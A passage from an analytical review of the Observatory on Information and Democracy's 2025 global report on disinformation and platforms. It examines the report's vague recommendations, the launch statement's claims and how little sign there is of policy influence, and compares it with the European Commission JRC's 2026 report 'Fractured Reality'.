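The report's recommendations are general and rarely name a law to pass or a sum to spend. This restraint makes sense for a global review, because a power to remove content that works well in one country could be used for censorship in another. The drawback is that few people would object to such general advice, and it gives a minister with a limited budget little idea of where to start.

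The Observatory's publicity makes the claim harder to maintain. One of the summaries on its *Reports* page is titled "Guidance for Policy Makers and Big Tech Companies", and in April 2025 it held an event in Amsterdam on "evaluating policy recommendations in the Dutch and EU context".

### The launch and what followed

The Forum announced the report on 15 January 2025 in *The Observatory on Information and Democracy presents the first global assessment*. Eight days earlier, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had said it would end its US fact-checking programme, which paid outside organisations to check posts. The Observatory linked the launch to this "radical content policy shift" and called the report a wake-up call.

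Mansell and colleagues finished the text before Meta's decision, but they had already warned that platforms were rolling back their measures against false information, and had asked researchers to monitor limits on fact-checking. Meta's decision showed how easily a company can abandon a voluntary measure.

The launch statement is not consistently careful about the effects of disinformation. Near the top, the Observatory on Information and Democracy says the report shows that disinformation is "a cause of democratic backsliding". Further down, it says the evidence does not establish that disinformation causes political polarisation. The two sentences do not strictly contradict each other, because backsliding and polarisation are different things, but a journalist who read only the first would get a much more confident message than one who read both.

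It is hard to find signs that the report has changed policy. The follow-up items that the Observatory on Information and Democracy lists next to its launch statement are events in London, Amsterdam and Sweden, two conferences, and coverage by the Brazilian news site G1. None of the titles mentions a decision by a government or a UN body. The launch statement says that the report "aligns with" the UN's Global Digital Compact, but this is not evidence of influence because UN members adopted the Compact in September 2024, before the report came out. The statement quotes Mansell but no outside reviewer.

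### A European report on the same problem

In April 2026 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published *Fractured Reality* (Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky et al., 2026), a review whose diagnosis is close to the Observatory's. *Fractured Reality* argues that platforms that make money from attention favour negative, emotional and divisive content, and that fighting only misinformation mostly treats symptoms. It also lists inequality and distrust of institutions among the underlying causes.

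The agreement gives the Observatory only limited support because Scharfbillig and colleagues used a similar method, a narrative review, and the two teams probably drew on much of the same research.

Unlike Mansell and colleagues, however, they set a standard for how much proof they require. Under this standard, which they call "minimum viable evidence", governments start testing remedies for a possible harm before researchers have firmly established it, then adjust as results come in. Critics may find this too permissive, especially since the evidence accepted includes some studies that have not yet been peer reviewed, but readers at least know what the standard is.

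The European authors, Scharfbillig and colleagues, also make proposals that a government could cost and debate, including a progressive tax on digital advertising to make subscription and non-profit platforms more competitive. Users could choose between ranking algorithms from different suppliers, and could let another company serve them using the data a platform already holds. The authors also want a large shared research centre on platforms, a "CERN for Data and Democracy". This puts them somewhere in the middle of the dispute over remedies. They want to change how platforms earn money, but their main target is the competition for attention, and they would let new companies use personal data too.

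The two reports differ most on ownership. Scharfbillig and colleagues argue that Europe cannot fully protect its democratic values while foreign companies control its main platforms, and they want public support for European infrastructure and decentralised networks such as Mastodon. Mansell and colleagues give a reason for caution with the example of Mercado Libre, a large Argentinian online marketplace and payments company. It depends on cloud services from Amazon and Google, but exploits its Latin American users' data much as the American companies do. A European platform that relied on targeted advertising would have the same incentive to exploit its users' data.
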